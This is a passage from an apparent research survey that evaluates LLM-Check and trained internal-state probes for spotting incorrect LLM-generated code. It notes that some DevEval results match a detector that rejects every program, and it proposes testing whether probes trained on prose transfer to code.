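LLM-Check's formula was developed on prose, but it has no trained parts, so it can be applied to code unchanged. Its accuracy was 0.56 to 0.67 on Bui and colleagues' standalone functions and 0.74 to 0.86 on DevEval. For three of the five models on DevEval, however, the figures match those of a detector that rejects every program. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, for example, accuracy was 0.74 and precision, averaged over the two labels in proportion to their frequency, was 0.54. If 74% of programs are wrong, a detector that rejects every program has a precision of 0.74 for the wrong programs and 0 for the correct ones, so the weighted average is 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55. The attention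 version of LLM-Check did beat guessing at finding wrong lines in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, so the formula has some use on code.

All three groups trained their probes on programs, so none tested whether a probe trained on prose works on code unchanged. That test would take little effort with a general-purpose model such as Llama 3 8B, which researchers have used both in studies of factual questions and in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on code. A researcher could train a probe on the model's TriviaQA answers and apply it to its MBPP solutions. A good result would be surprising, because CodeTD lost 11 to 15 points even when moved between two sets of short Python functions.
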